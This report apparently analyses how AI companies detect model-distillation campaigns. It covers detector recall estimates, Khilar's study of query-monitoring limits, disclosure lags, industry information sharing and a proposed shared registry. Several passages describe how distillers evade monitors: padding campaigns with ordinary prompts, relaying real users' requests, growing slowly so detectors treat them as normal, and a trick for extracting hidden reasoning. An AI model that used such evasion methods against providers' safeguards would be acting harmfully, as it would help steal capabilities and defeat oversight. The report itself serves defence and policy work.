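In a hypothetical test, a company plants 20 campaigns and finds 12, so its recall is 60 percent. If it also detected 9 real campaigns that year, the estimated total is 9 / 0.6 = 15, so it missed an estimated 6. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 36 to 81 percent, which puts the estimated total between about 11 and 25.

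That range reflects only the uncertainty about recall. Even if recall were exactly 60 percent, a company facing 15 campaigns a year would find 9 on average, but the number would vary between 6 and 12 in about 94 percent of years. Planting more campaigns reduces the uncertainty about recall slowly, and the company would need to plant more than 90 to know recall to within 10 percentage points.

The choice of campaigns to plant matters at least as much as the number. Suppose that 10 of the 20 were crude and 10 stealthy, and that the company found 9 of the crude ones and 3 of the stealthy ones, which is still 12 out of 20. If four in five real campaigns are stealthy, recall against real campaigns is only 42 percent, and the estimated total based on 9 detected campaigns is about 21. Nobody can know the true mix without knowing about the campaigns that were missed.

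Planted campaigns are probably easier to find than real ones. The people who design them mostly know the tricks that the company has already caught, and a test that uses fresh accounts and a few company payment cards isn't hidden among a reseller's thousands of other customers. A small team is also unlikely to have customers whose requests it could relay, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did. Planted campaigns could instead be harder to find if the testers know exactly what the detectors look for, which an outside lab would have to discover by trial and error.

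The closest published work to such a test is Khilar (2026), *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, which inserted artificial campaigns into WildChat, a log of real people's conversations with a chatbot. Each campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, and no account was busier than a typical user that week. The detectors used only the text of the requests, without payment or network data. Khilar tuned them on earlier traffic, then ran them once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks.

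| Type of campaign | Share of the 17 weeks in which a detector caught it |
|---|---|
| Prompts taken from training datasets | 86–100% |
| The same, padded with ordinary users' prompts | 50–96% for one detector, 0% for two others |
| Ordinary users' prompts, picked for their training value | 0% |

A single recall figure would mean little without a description of the campaigns it was measured on. Recall varies between campaigns because ordinary users also act in groups. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a firm's scripts send one template from several accounts. A detector that looks for coordinated groups can pick out a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than the most distinctive of these innocent groups.

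Khilar derives a ceiling on recall from this. If innocent groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks, and the company tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, then no test based on requests alone can catch the campaign more than α/π of the time. With false alarms in 1 percent of weeks and lookalikes in 10 percent, the ceiling is 10 percent. Campaigns that relay real users' requests may come close to this case, in which a better detector would not help.

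The real figure for a large provider could be much worse than those in the table. The 50 planted accounts made up between 14 and 50 percent of all accounts in a given week, but they would be only 0.05 percent of 100,000 accounts. When Khilar lowered the share to 2.5 percent or less, no detector both kept false alarms down and caught campaigns reliably.

Companies, however, have payment and network data. When Khilar gave the method 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, as an investigator might after tracing a stolen card, it found 96 to 100 percent of the campaign's accounts. The conditions were favorable because the method was told the campaign's size and Khilar set the threshold with access to the test data.

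Recall for campaigns also differs from recall for accounts. In the tuning weeks, when Khilar's main detector caught a campaign, nearly every account it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. A company with these results could truthfully say it had found the campaign while most of its accounts kept collecting answers.

Detection also depends on the background traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whether a batch of requests has the same statistical distribution as normal traffic. Its detector caught 100 percent of batches that came purely from attackers and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of innocent ones. Khilar ran the same kind of test on the WildChat tuning weeks. It caught a campaign of generated math problems in 60 percent of weeks, and raised false alarms in 11.6 percent of weeks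 when it was set to allow 1 percent.

Khilar also trained a small student model on the answers from each type of campaign. The types that escaped every detector improved the student at most 42 percent as much as an easily detected type did. If that holds for large models, which Khilar didn't test, a count of missed campaigns would overstate how much capability they had transferred.

KultureGeek reports that internal and external teams attacked Anthropic's filters against extraction requests, and that Anthropic then fixed the gaps they found. Like OpenAI's automated attacks on its own models, this tests the filters but gives little information about recall.

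### Searching old logs with new detectors

A company that builds a better detector can run it on stored traffic to find campaigns the old one missed. If the old detector found 6 campaigns and the new one finds 3 more in the same logs, the old detector's recall was at most 6 out of 9, or 67 percent. It may have been lower, because both detectors could have missed others. This method uses real campaigns, so the company doesn't have to guess how distillers behave, as it does when it plants test campaigns.

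OpenAI did this on a small scale in July, when it looked for prompts related to a campaign it already knew about. Searching without a known campaign to start from is harder. Detectors learn what normal traffic looks like from past weeks, so they can learn to treat a slowly growing campaign as normal. When a planted campaign grew this way in one of Khilar's experiments, detection fell sharply for all the detectors and nearly to zero for two. A company searching its 2025 logs therefore needs a period of traffic it trusts to be clean, and it may not have one.

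Searching past traffic with a new detector also requires the logs. Anthropic's storage rule for its Fable models covers 30 days, so a detector finished in September could search August's prompts but probably not June's. Payment and login records may last longer, and would still allow some searches for linked accounts. Security teams have the same difficulty when they investigate break-ins. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, describes intrusions that used a tool called BRICKSTORM and lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, so they can't find out how the intruder got in.

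A company can count the same campaign twice, once at the time and again later with better tools, and compare the totals for the same dates. Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba don't allow this comparison because they cover different periods. A letter of 10 June to two senators gave 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026), which cites Reuters. The September report gave over 151 million for May to July. Alibaba had no comment on the letter, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*.

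Anthropic may at first have seen more than a fifth of the campaign, because the two periods share only the 36 days from 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June count fell in those days, that count could be complete only if the other 122 million took place in the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, at about 2.2 million a day. That rate is quite possible, since the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. The June count averages 640,000 a day, so Alibaba would have had to speed up between three and four times, perhaps because it had found a method that worked.

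The figures also fit a very different story.

| Assumption | Exchanges from 22 April to 5 June | Share that Anthropic had counted by June | Average per day after 5 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June count was complete | 28.8 million | 100% | About 2.2 million |
| Alibaba kept a steady pace from April to July | About 74 million | 39% | About 1.6 million |

Anything between these rows is also possible, so the figures can't show how much Anthropic had missed by June. The account numbers make the comparison even less reliable. The June letter mentions nearly 25,000 accounts, which works out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, compared with about 850 at the peak described in the September report. Alibaba may have changed its methods, or Anthropic may have changed how it assigns accounts to Alibaba. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of exchanges it now attributes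 to Alibaba for 22 April to 5 June.

### How long campaigns take to come out

Disclosure lag is the time from a campaign's first activity to its detection and then to its publication. It affects any count of campaigns because the most recent ones are the least likely to be public yet.

| Campaign | First reported activity | Disclosed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba against Claude | 22 April 2026 | 10 June 2026, in the letter to senators | 49 days |
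| OpenAI's July case | 1 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 91 days |
| DeepSeek against Claude | July 2026 | September 2026 | About 2 months |
| Xiaomi against Claude | March 2026 | September 2026 | About 6 months |
| StepFun against Claude and GPT | Late 2025 | 8 September 2026, by the agencies | At least 8 months |

Each lag includes both the time taken to detect a campaign and the time taken to publish, and the disclosures seldom give the detection date needed to separate the two. OpenAI had stopped the July campaign by the 28th and published 64 days later, so most of that lag came after detection. In the Xiaomi case, Anthropic might have noticed the accounts in April and waited for its next report, or it might not have found them until August, which would mean that detection was slow.

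The agencies' dates suggest that some campaigns against Claude ran for months before Anthropic publicly disclosed them. According to the advisory, Alibaba and StepFun were both distilling Claude in late 2025. Anthropic's February post names neither company, and the earliest Alibaba activity for which Anthropic has published a count is from April 2026. But Anthropic may have known about the earlier activity without disclosing it, and several other dates in the advisory are wrong, so this evidence is worth following up but doesn't establish that Anthropic missed the campaigns.

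With enough dated cases, an analyst could correct for the lag, much as epidemiologists do when hospitals report infections late. Suppose that, of past campaigns that eventually became public, 40 percent did so within three months of starting. If 4 campaigns from the latest quarter are public, about 10 eventually will be. The five rows above are far too few to estimate that percentage, and it could change at any time because each company decides when to publish. The correction also leaves out campaigns that nobody ever discloses.

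### How computer security measures the same unknown

Companies that defend networks don't know how many intruders they have missed either, but for years they have measured a closely related quantity called dwell time. Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026) defines it as the number of days an attacker is inside a system before anyone detects them. Mandiant publishes the median every year from its own investigations. The median was 416 days about 15 years ago, according to TechTarget's *News brief*, and had fallen to 11 by 2024. It rose to 14 in 2025.

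The long decline in the time intrusions go undetected came partly from better monitoring and partly from the spread of ransomware, whose operators announce themselves to demand payment. Distillers have good reason to stay hidden, so espionage is the closer comparison. The median time to detect espionage intrusions was 122 days in 2025.

The rise to 14 days doesn't necessarily mean that defenders got worse. Mandiant attributes it largely to long-running espionage and to similarly long intrusions by North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. In the same year, the share of intrusions that victims first detected themselves rose from 43 to 52 percent. A median for distillation campaigns could rise in the same misleading way if more of the quiet ones were discovered.

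Mandiant also records how each intrusion was first discovered. In 2025, victims found 52 percent themselves, outsiders reported 34 percent, and attackers announced the other 14 percent. Attackers' announcements have no equivalent in distillation, and if they are excluded, outsiders were first in about 40 percent of cases. Victims had not yet found these intrusions themselves, so the share gives a rough idea of how much a company overlooks. The median time to detection was about 9 days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 when an outsider reported it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

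Mandiant's figures for dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds, just as any list of distillation campaigns leaves out undetected campaigns. They also come from organizations that brought in Mandiant, which may not be typical. They are still useful because one firm has recorded the same few facts about hundreds of cases in the same way each year, so changes from year to year are at least informative.

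AI companies could record who first noticed each campaign, but public accounts seldom include this information. The 2024 case that led OpenAI to suspect DeepSeek would count as an outside report, because Microsoft's security team saw the traffic before OpenAI acted. For its February cases, Anthropic says industry partners had in some instances seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it doesn't say whether any of those partners saw them first.

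## What companies share now, and what holds them back

A lab that collects answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini leaves part of the evidence with each of three competitors. Suppose it opens 120 accounts, 40 with each company, and pays for all of them from one batch of virtual cards. If each company investigates only groups of 100 or more linked accounts, none will investigate these, although the combined group is large enough. Companies exchange some information that could help them detect such campaigns. Most of what outsiders know about this exchange concerns one industry body, which publishes little.

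### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, only among themselves, about the most serious risks from advanced AI, such as its use in biological weapons or major cyberattacks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share: weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities found in models.

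The announcement doesn't mention distillation, and neither does a longer account from May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it, which would plausibly cover thousands of accounts opened under false names. Distillation fits the agreement's purpose less well, because a student model that learns to write better code from Claude costs Anthropic money but doesn't obviously endanger the public.

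Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, connected the two before a House subcommittee in June. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argues that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards, so criminals could end up with a freely downloadable student model that is good at hacking. The argument is stronger for hacking than for legal work and customer service dialogue, which the NSA, CISA and FBI also list among the skills that Chinese companies distilled.

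On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share information for detecting distillation that breaks their terms. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), Bloomberg also found that this sharing was still limited because the companies were unsure how much antitrust law lets them exchange.

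Forum members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all tied to safety and security, such as improving their detectors or profiling threat actors. Publishing a case is not one of them. More sharing inside the forum therefore needn't add to public knowledge, and all six members could know about a campaign that never appears in a public report.

It is hard to tell how much information members share through the forum, or how quickly. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, part of an outside assessment of AI companies, found that the details of how the agreement is used were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. In May the forum reported "concrete" improvements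 at member firms, but it did not say how many items were shared or how quickly, and it gave no example involving distillation.

How quickly companies need to share information depends on how long it stays useful. A new trick for extracting hidden reasoning may work for months, so a briefing a week later is still useful. The forum has arranged briefings like this for researchers at other members, covering jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's threat reports. But the details of a stolen card are useful only until the operator replaces it, which might be the next day, and nothing the forum has published indicates that it can pass them on in time.

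### Direct contacts

Some companies also work together directly. Microsoft's security team spotted the suspicious traffic in 2024 that led OpenAI to suspect DeepSeek, and OpenAI worked with outside providers to shut down the July 2026 campaign. Anthropic's February attributions relied "in some cases" on industry partners who had seen the same actors and behavior on their own platforms.

The February cases are the best public evidence that sharing works, but that evidence is limited. Anthropic doesn't identify the partners or say which of the three campaigns they corroborated. If it sent a partner a list of internet addresses and the partner found them in its own logs, the match would show that one operator used both services, but it wouldn't independently confirm that the operator was DeepSeek. Anthropic also doesn't claim that a partner's tip uncovered any of the campaigns, so the cases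 are better evidence that sharing helps with attribution than that it helps find campaigns everyone has missed.

July was a better test, because OpenAI and Anthropic both linked the same extraction technique to Moonshot that month. They published their accounts in September, more than five months after Bloomberg reported that they were sharing information about distillation, but neither account makes clear whether they saw the same operation. Comparing payment cards and addresses might have answered that within hours. They may have made that comparison without publishing the result.

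Cloud platforms hold much of the missing evidence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the three big American clouds, already belong to the forum. The obstacles to sharing the evidence are mostly inside these companies and in their contracts. CNAS observes that a cloud provider's security, trust and safety, and commercial teams may each hold part of the evidence, and that complicated deals between cloud providers and developers can leave it unclear who is responsible for stopping a campaign.

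### What the US government has promised

American officials and lawmakers have announced or proposed several channels since January 2025. None of those known to be running was built for distillation.

| Date | Channel | What it carries, or would carry | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CISA's voluntary playbook | AI cybersecurity information | Published |
| July 2025 | AI information-sharing center | Threats to AI security | Under discussion in February; no launch announced |
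| April 2026 | White House memo | Government warnings to companies about distillers and their methods | Public advisory in September; extent of private warnings unknown |
| April 2026 | House bill on model theft | Companies' confidential reports to the government about distillation | Through committee, not yet law |
| June 2026 | Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Software vulnerabilities | Running since August |
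| October 2026 | Bipartisan bill on guidance | Federal guidance on distillation attacks | Proposed |

The information-sharing center has been in preparation the longest. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies warn each other about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan split the job between Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and a Commerce Department center that works on AI standards. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, called the AI center the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

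Some of the delay may reflect doubt about whether the new center is needed. IT-ISAC, the existing center for information technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the established centers could do the work. Meserole likewise told the House subcommittee that strengthening channels people already trust would be faster than building new ones. IT-ISAC and Meserole's organization both run such channels, so their preference is to be expected. But Meserole has a point about speed, because a new center would have to persuade the same cautious lawyers to sign another agreement.

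The US government can set up information sharing quickly. President Trump ordered an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse on 2 June 2026. In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services would compare the software flaws that AI systems find, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. By August, CISA and the Treasury had launched Gold Eagle, a tool that checks incoming reports of flaws and removes duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a system built around flaws that can be patched, so a report that 4,000 fake accounts are harvesting Claude's reasoning would have no obvious place in it.

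The White House's main promises about distillation, in the memo of 23 April signed by science adviser Michael Kratsios and quoted by Just Security, were to tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how, to develop best practices with them, and to help them coordinate. The government partly kept the first promise in its September advisory, which named six companies and described their methods. It may have told AI companies more in private.

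The third promise bears most on undetected campaigns. In September the agencies urged companies to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, because distillers spread their requests to avoid detection in any one place. They also reported that Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. If a company bans a distiller and tells nobody, the traffic may therefore just move to another company. The advice is sound, but an advisory can't give companies a place to correlate activity or legal protection for doing so.

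A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. It would create a confidential channel for companies to report distillation to the government and require an official public list of attackers. CNAS notes that the Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April, and Just Security expected that its supporters might attach it to the annual defense bill. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) named three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that congressional leaders had agreed to include in the defense bill. The distillation bill was not among them, although the final text had not come out. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a more modest proposal from October, under which the standards agency NIST would write guidance.

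AI companies also don't fit well into the government's existing arrangements. Washington organizes much of its cooperation with industry around critical infrastructure such as banking and energy, and CISA set up new councils for this purpose in July (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). But AI is not a designated sector of its own. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report that called for making it one and putting CISA in charge. The White House has since formed an AI task force without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

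That task force discussed standards on 12 November for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule. On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the administration's AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set for board reviews, outside auditors and controls on the companies' own models, but none for sharing information about distillation.

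### Whether anyone keeps a common record

There appears to be no public registry where several companies record distillation campaigns and can search the shared entries. The forum and the agencies have not described a private one either.

A confidential registry could already exist, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The forum's members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks and could easily do the same with records of distillation campaigns. The security agencies presumably keep case files too, since someone had to assemble the six companies' entries in the advisory.

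Public catalogs cover AI attacks and incidents. MITRE ATLAS, for instance, classifies techniques for attacking AI systems. Such a catalog can describe distillers' use of residential proxies, but it can't safely list the card numbers and addresses that would let OpenAI recognize a campaign Anthropic has just found.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that 40 accounts used for distillation were opened with the same payment card, and OpenAI checks its own records and decides for itself what to do. This exchange looks like ordinary cooperation against fraud.

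Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. If they agreed to refuse service to everyone on a joint list, the list could include an American startup that paid its bills and distilled a rival product. A court might see this as a group boycott, in which established companies jointly shut out a newcomer. Sharing carries less legal risk the more it focuses on stolen cards and false identities rather than on who may compete.

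According to Just Security, exchanging narrow security information would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. But lawyers have to apply this test case by case, and cautious ones will hold their companies back until they get clearer guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2014, when they jointly stated that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked both agencies for a similar statement about distillation and wants Congress to follow it with a statute. Meserole also asked for guidance, especially on distillation, and added that companies need to know what export control law permits them to share.

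A lawsuit has since given company lawyers another reason for caution. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, over their leaders' public support for slowing AI development. The subscribers call this an illegal agreement among competitors, according to an Associated Press report that month. The three companies that Bloomberg found sharing information about distillation are all defendants, though the alleged agreement does not involve distillation.

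The companies disagree about how much the law restricts them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems about right for distillation, because a short statement from regulators could allow companies to share the tip about a stolen card, whereas a broad exemption could also protect the joint blacklist.

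### A protective law close to expiry

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of sharing (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Congress also used the act to put the 2014 antitrust statement into law and extend it, according to Just Security.

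It is unclear whether the act covers distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes any action that solely involves breaking consumer terms of service or a consumer license. A campaign that uses stolen cards and access keys clearly goes further than that. The case is harder when a lab pays a transfer station in full but ignores the model owner's rules. The owner could argue that its API contracts are with businesses and so aren't consumer terms, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

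The act will also lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. It originally ran for ten years, to September 2025, and Congress has kept it in force since then with short extensions. The House-passed defense bill would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision.

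The obstacle to renewing the act is the Senate, whose own defense bill stalled in July when a vote to begin debate failed, 50 to 46. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. Eastland wrote in early December that the final defense package was nearly ready, but did not mention the act.

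Congress could instead add another short extension to the temporary funding bill that it must pass by the same date. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that lawmakers had not agreed on how to proceed with that bill. If the act lapses, companies will still be free to share information, but they will no longer have its legal protection, which some lawyers were unsure extended to distillation.

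### Privacy, secrets and wrong names

The details that best identify a campaign are often personal data, and many of them belong to someone other than the distiller. A stolen card number belongs to the cardholder, and a residential proxy's IP address belongs to a household that may not know its connection is being used. The 2015 act requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat before they share the data, and deciding what to remove takes judgment and therefore time.

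Prompts are even more sensitive. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their own customers' requests to Claude, so a sample that Anthropic passed to Google as evidence might contain a customer's medical question or a company's source code. Privacy is a good reason to withhold such samples, but a weaker one to withhold the wording of an extraction trick or the name of a server, which need not identify an ordinary customer.

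Cloud providers have made stronger promises. AWS, for example, guarantees that it won't share customers' traffic with the models' developers. In principle AWS could still look for distillers itself and close their accounts, but CNAS warns that privacy commitments may limit how a cloud provider uses such information even internally.

Companies also have their own secrets to protect. An indicator can reveal how a detector works. If distillers learn that a company flags any group of accounts whose traffic stops in the same minute, they know exactly what to change. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Competitors could also learn from campaign records which of a company's models distillers value most and where its defenses are weak. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property, and its limits on use should prevent a member from openly using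 another's troubles in a sales pitch, but the member's staff will still know what they have read.

Wrongly flagging an account does more damage when the company shares the flag. In the earlier hypothetical example, a strict classifier flagged about 3,100 accounts, of which about 100 belonged to innocent customers. If the company passed this list to two competitors and they closed every matching account without checking, an innocent customer who used all three services would lose access to all of them, and might never learn that the closures had the same cause.

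Naming the organization behind the accounts is riskier, since a company that loses customers over a false accusation may sue for defamation. Even careful accusers can disagree, as Anthropic and the agencies do about how much Moonshot relied on Claude Fable 5. Companies could avoid this problem by sharing the indicators without the name. OpenAI could search its own logs for a payment card without knowing that Anthropic suspects Alibaba. It would then reach its own conclusion about who was responsible, so any later agreement between the two companies would be better evidence.

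### Why a competitor might keep quiet

Even if every legal doubt were removed, companies might still not want to share. The company that investigates a campaign pays for the work and takes the legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to competitors, so each company would rather receive tips than write them. The forum acknowledges in its brief that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value when participants fear a competitive disadvantage.

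A company may even gain briefly if distillers move elsewhere. Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable and turned to other models whose safeguards they considered weaker. If Anthropic doesn't warn its competitors in such a case, the next campaign harms one of them instead. But the resulting student model will also compete with Claude, and it may be cheaper. This shared interest in stopping distillation is probably why three competitors began cooperating. It is strongest against foreign labs that threaten all of them, and would be weaker against a small American company that distilled only one of their models.

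Cloud providers have less reason than model developers to share information about distillation. CNAS points out that their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead, and that they also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. A developer loses more by helping a competitor than it earns from a distiller's requests, but that may not be true of a cloud provider that sells both companies' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have incentives both ways, since all three have their own models or large stakes in companies that make them.

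### Who is outside the circle

SpaceXAI is the most obvious company missing from the forum. The agencies list its Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled, and it has signed the White House accord, but it was not one of the forum's six members when Meserole testified in June. In February the forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. In May it said it was still working on expansion.

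All six members are American, so a foreign lab such as Mistral, in Paris, would have to rely on direct contacts or on what American companies choose to publish. Meserole's request for clarity about export controls suggests that admitting foreign labs would raise further legal questions. The agencies want allied nations involved in sharing, but a European government can't pass on information that its companies never receive.

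Aggregators such as OpenRouter can link the requests that one customer sends to several companies. They are also outside the current sharing arrangements, although the agencies specifically include them in their call to correlate activity. Transfer stations could link even more of the traffic, but they have strong reason to refuse.

The accused companies and their customers can't see what the forum's members tell each other about them. Moonshot publicly denied Kratsios's claim that it had distilled Fable, but it couldn't respond if Anthropic accused it privately to Google. Neither could a legitimate business whose accounts happened to share a proxy with a distiller's.

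## How a shared registry would work

The closest thing to a published plan for a registry is a June 2026 proposal by CNAS researchers Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum for American developers, cloud providers and aggregators to run a shared database of signs of distillation. The idea comes from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes of terrorist content. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file or text. The same input always gives the same hash, so a company can recognize a known video without receiving a copy. Under the proposal, members would hash suspicious prompts and other signals, and matching hashes from two companies would suggest that one campaign was using both.

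Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum could plausibly host the registry if it admits xAI and lets aggregators such as OpenRouter join solely for this purpose. The proposal doesn't specify what an entry would contain, who could correct it, or how to stop members from recovering a customer's details from a hash.

Other proposals address distillation less specifically or not at all. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from another think tank, calls for amending the House bill on model theft to address industry cooperation. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and opened it for comment in August. According to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn affected organizations and publish lessons. Axios' *Tech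 companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that members would have to disclose certain failures of AI agents and keep detailed records of them. SAFE's confidential reporting and neutral management would also suit a distillation registry.

### What goes into an entry

Ideally each registry entry would describe one campaign, but a company rarely sees a whole campaign. It sees a cluster of accounts that share a payment card, a timing pattern or a prompt template. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single cluster can contain several campaigns. Alibaba's campaign was also split across clusters when it moved to a second pool of accounts.

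A registry could deal with both problems by having companies file clusters and link them to campaigns later. Transfer stations would need their own records, because they outlast any one customer and serve other kinds of misuse. The people behind the fake dating apps in Anthropic's September report, for example, also reached Claude through Chinese resellers. Toner told the Senate that measures against distillation should also help against other threats, and records of transfer stations would do that.

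The table lists the fields a campaign's record would need. The last column gives the entries for Zhipu's later campaign, which was aimed at hacking skills, based on what Anthropic has published.

| Field | What it records | Zhipu's campaign for hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| First and latest activity | Dates from each company's logs | Before the release of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 model; no exact dates |
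| Detection date | When each company first suspected a campaign | Unknown |
| How found | Own detector, search of old logs, outside tip or registry match | Unknown |
| Access route | Developer's own API, cloud platform, aggregator or transfer station | Unknown |
| Models targeted | Each model and its use, such as teacher or grader | Another American lab's top model as teacher; Claude Opus 4.6 mainly as grader; abandoned attempts on Claude Fable |
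| Size | Accounts and exchanges, with the counting rule | No separate count |
| Indicators | Cards, addresses and prompt hashes, each with an expiry date | None public |
| Confidence | One rating for whether it is distillation, another for who did it | "High" for who did it |
| Attribution | The organization responsible, if known | Zhipu |

Anthropic presumably has most of the missing information. The most useful field for estimating how many campaigns go undetected would be how each company found the campaign, because comparing two companies' lists only works if they found campaigns independently. A company should therefore have to file its own clusters before it can search anyone else's. Otherwise OpenAI could read Anthropic's entry, find the same operator in its own logs and record that as an independent discovery.

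A registry also needs a rule about the size of the cases it accepts. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extraction "at scale" by or for a foreign adversary, partly to leave out minor violations. That makes sense for sanctions, but a registry with the same rule would exclude a group of 40 suspicious accounts, which is the kind of evidence a company can't interpret alone. However, Meserole warned Congress that important signals can get lost as the volume of information grows. The registry could accept small groups of accounts but show them to investigators only when they match another company's filing.

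### Who can file, search and correct entries

Lantern, a program through which companies warn each other about child sexual abuse online, has already had to settle most of these questions. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched it in 2023, and its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* describes the rules. Applicants must show that they have staff to review warnings by hand, and must sign a legal agreement with the other members. Members have a compliance check every year, which one of the 26 failed in 2024. Each warning, called a signal, carries a tag from a common list and a note on whether the sender has reviewed the case. Recipients must check it against their own policies before they act, and Lantern doesn't automate enforcement.

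Members don't all need the same rights. During a trial, Lantern gave financial companies a separate database that they could read but not add to. In a distillation registry, OpenRouter could instead confirm that accounts at two developers belong to one customer, without being able to browse the developers' information.

Somebody also has to run the registry. The Frontier Model Forum could, but it depends on its six member companies, so a competitor such as SpaceXAI might hesitate to give the Forum a list of its own weak points. Another option comes from American banking. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions that tell each other about suspected money laundering, and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, lets a body that isn't a financial institution run an association for sharing this information.

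A registry could mistakenly merge entries from different labs. In July, DeepSeek and Moonshot used the same trick to make Claude write out hidden reasoning from earlier conversations, so a registry that merged every cluster using that trick would have recorded the two labs as one. A shared payment card is a better reason to merge entries, but two customers of one transfer station could also share a card. The registry should therefore keep the original entries and record each merger as a link that investigators can undo.

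On Lantern, only the company that filed a signal can remove it. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, because the signals no longer met the rules or had reached their age limit. The total doesn't separate the two reasons, so it can't be used as an error rate. A company that has moved on to other cases may leave a mistake in place for months. A distillation registry could let its operator suspend a disputed entry and notify every member that had downloaded it, since some of them might already have closed an innocent customer's account.

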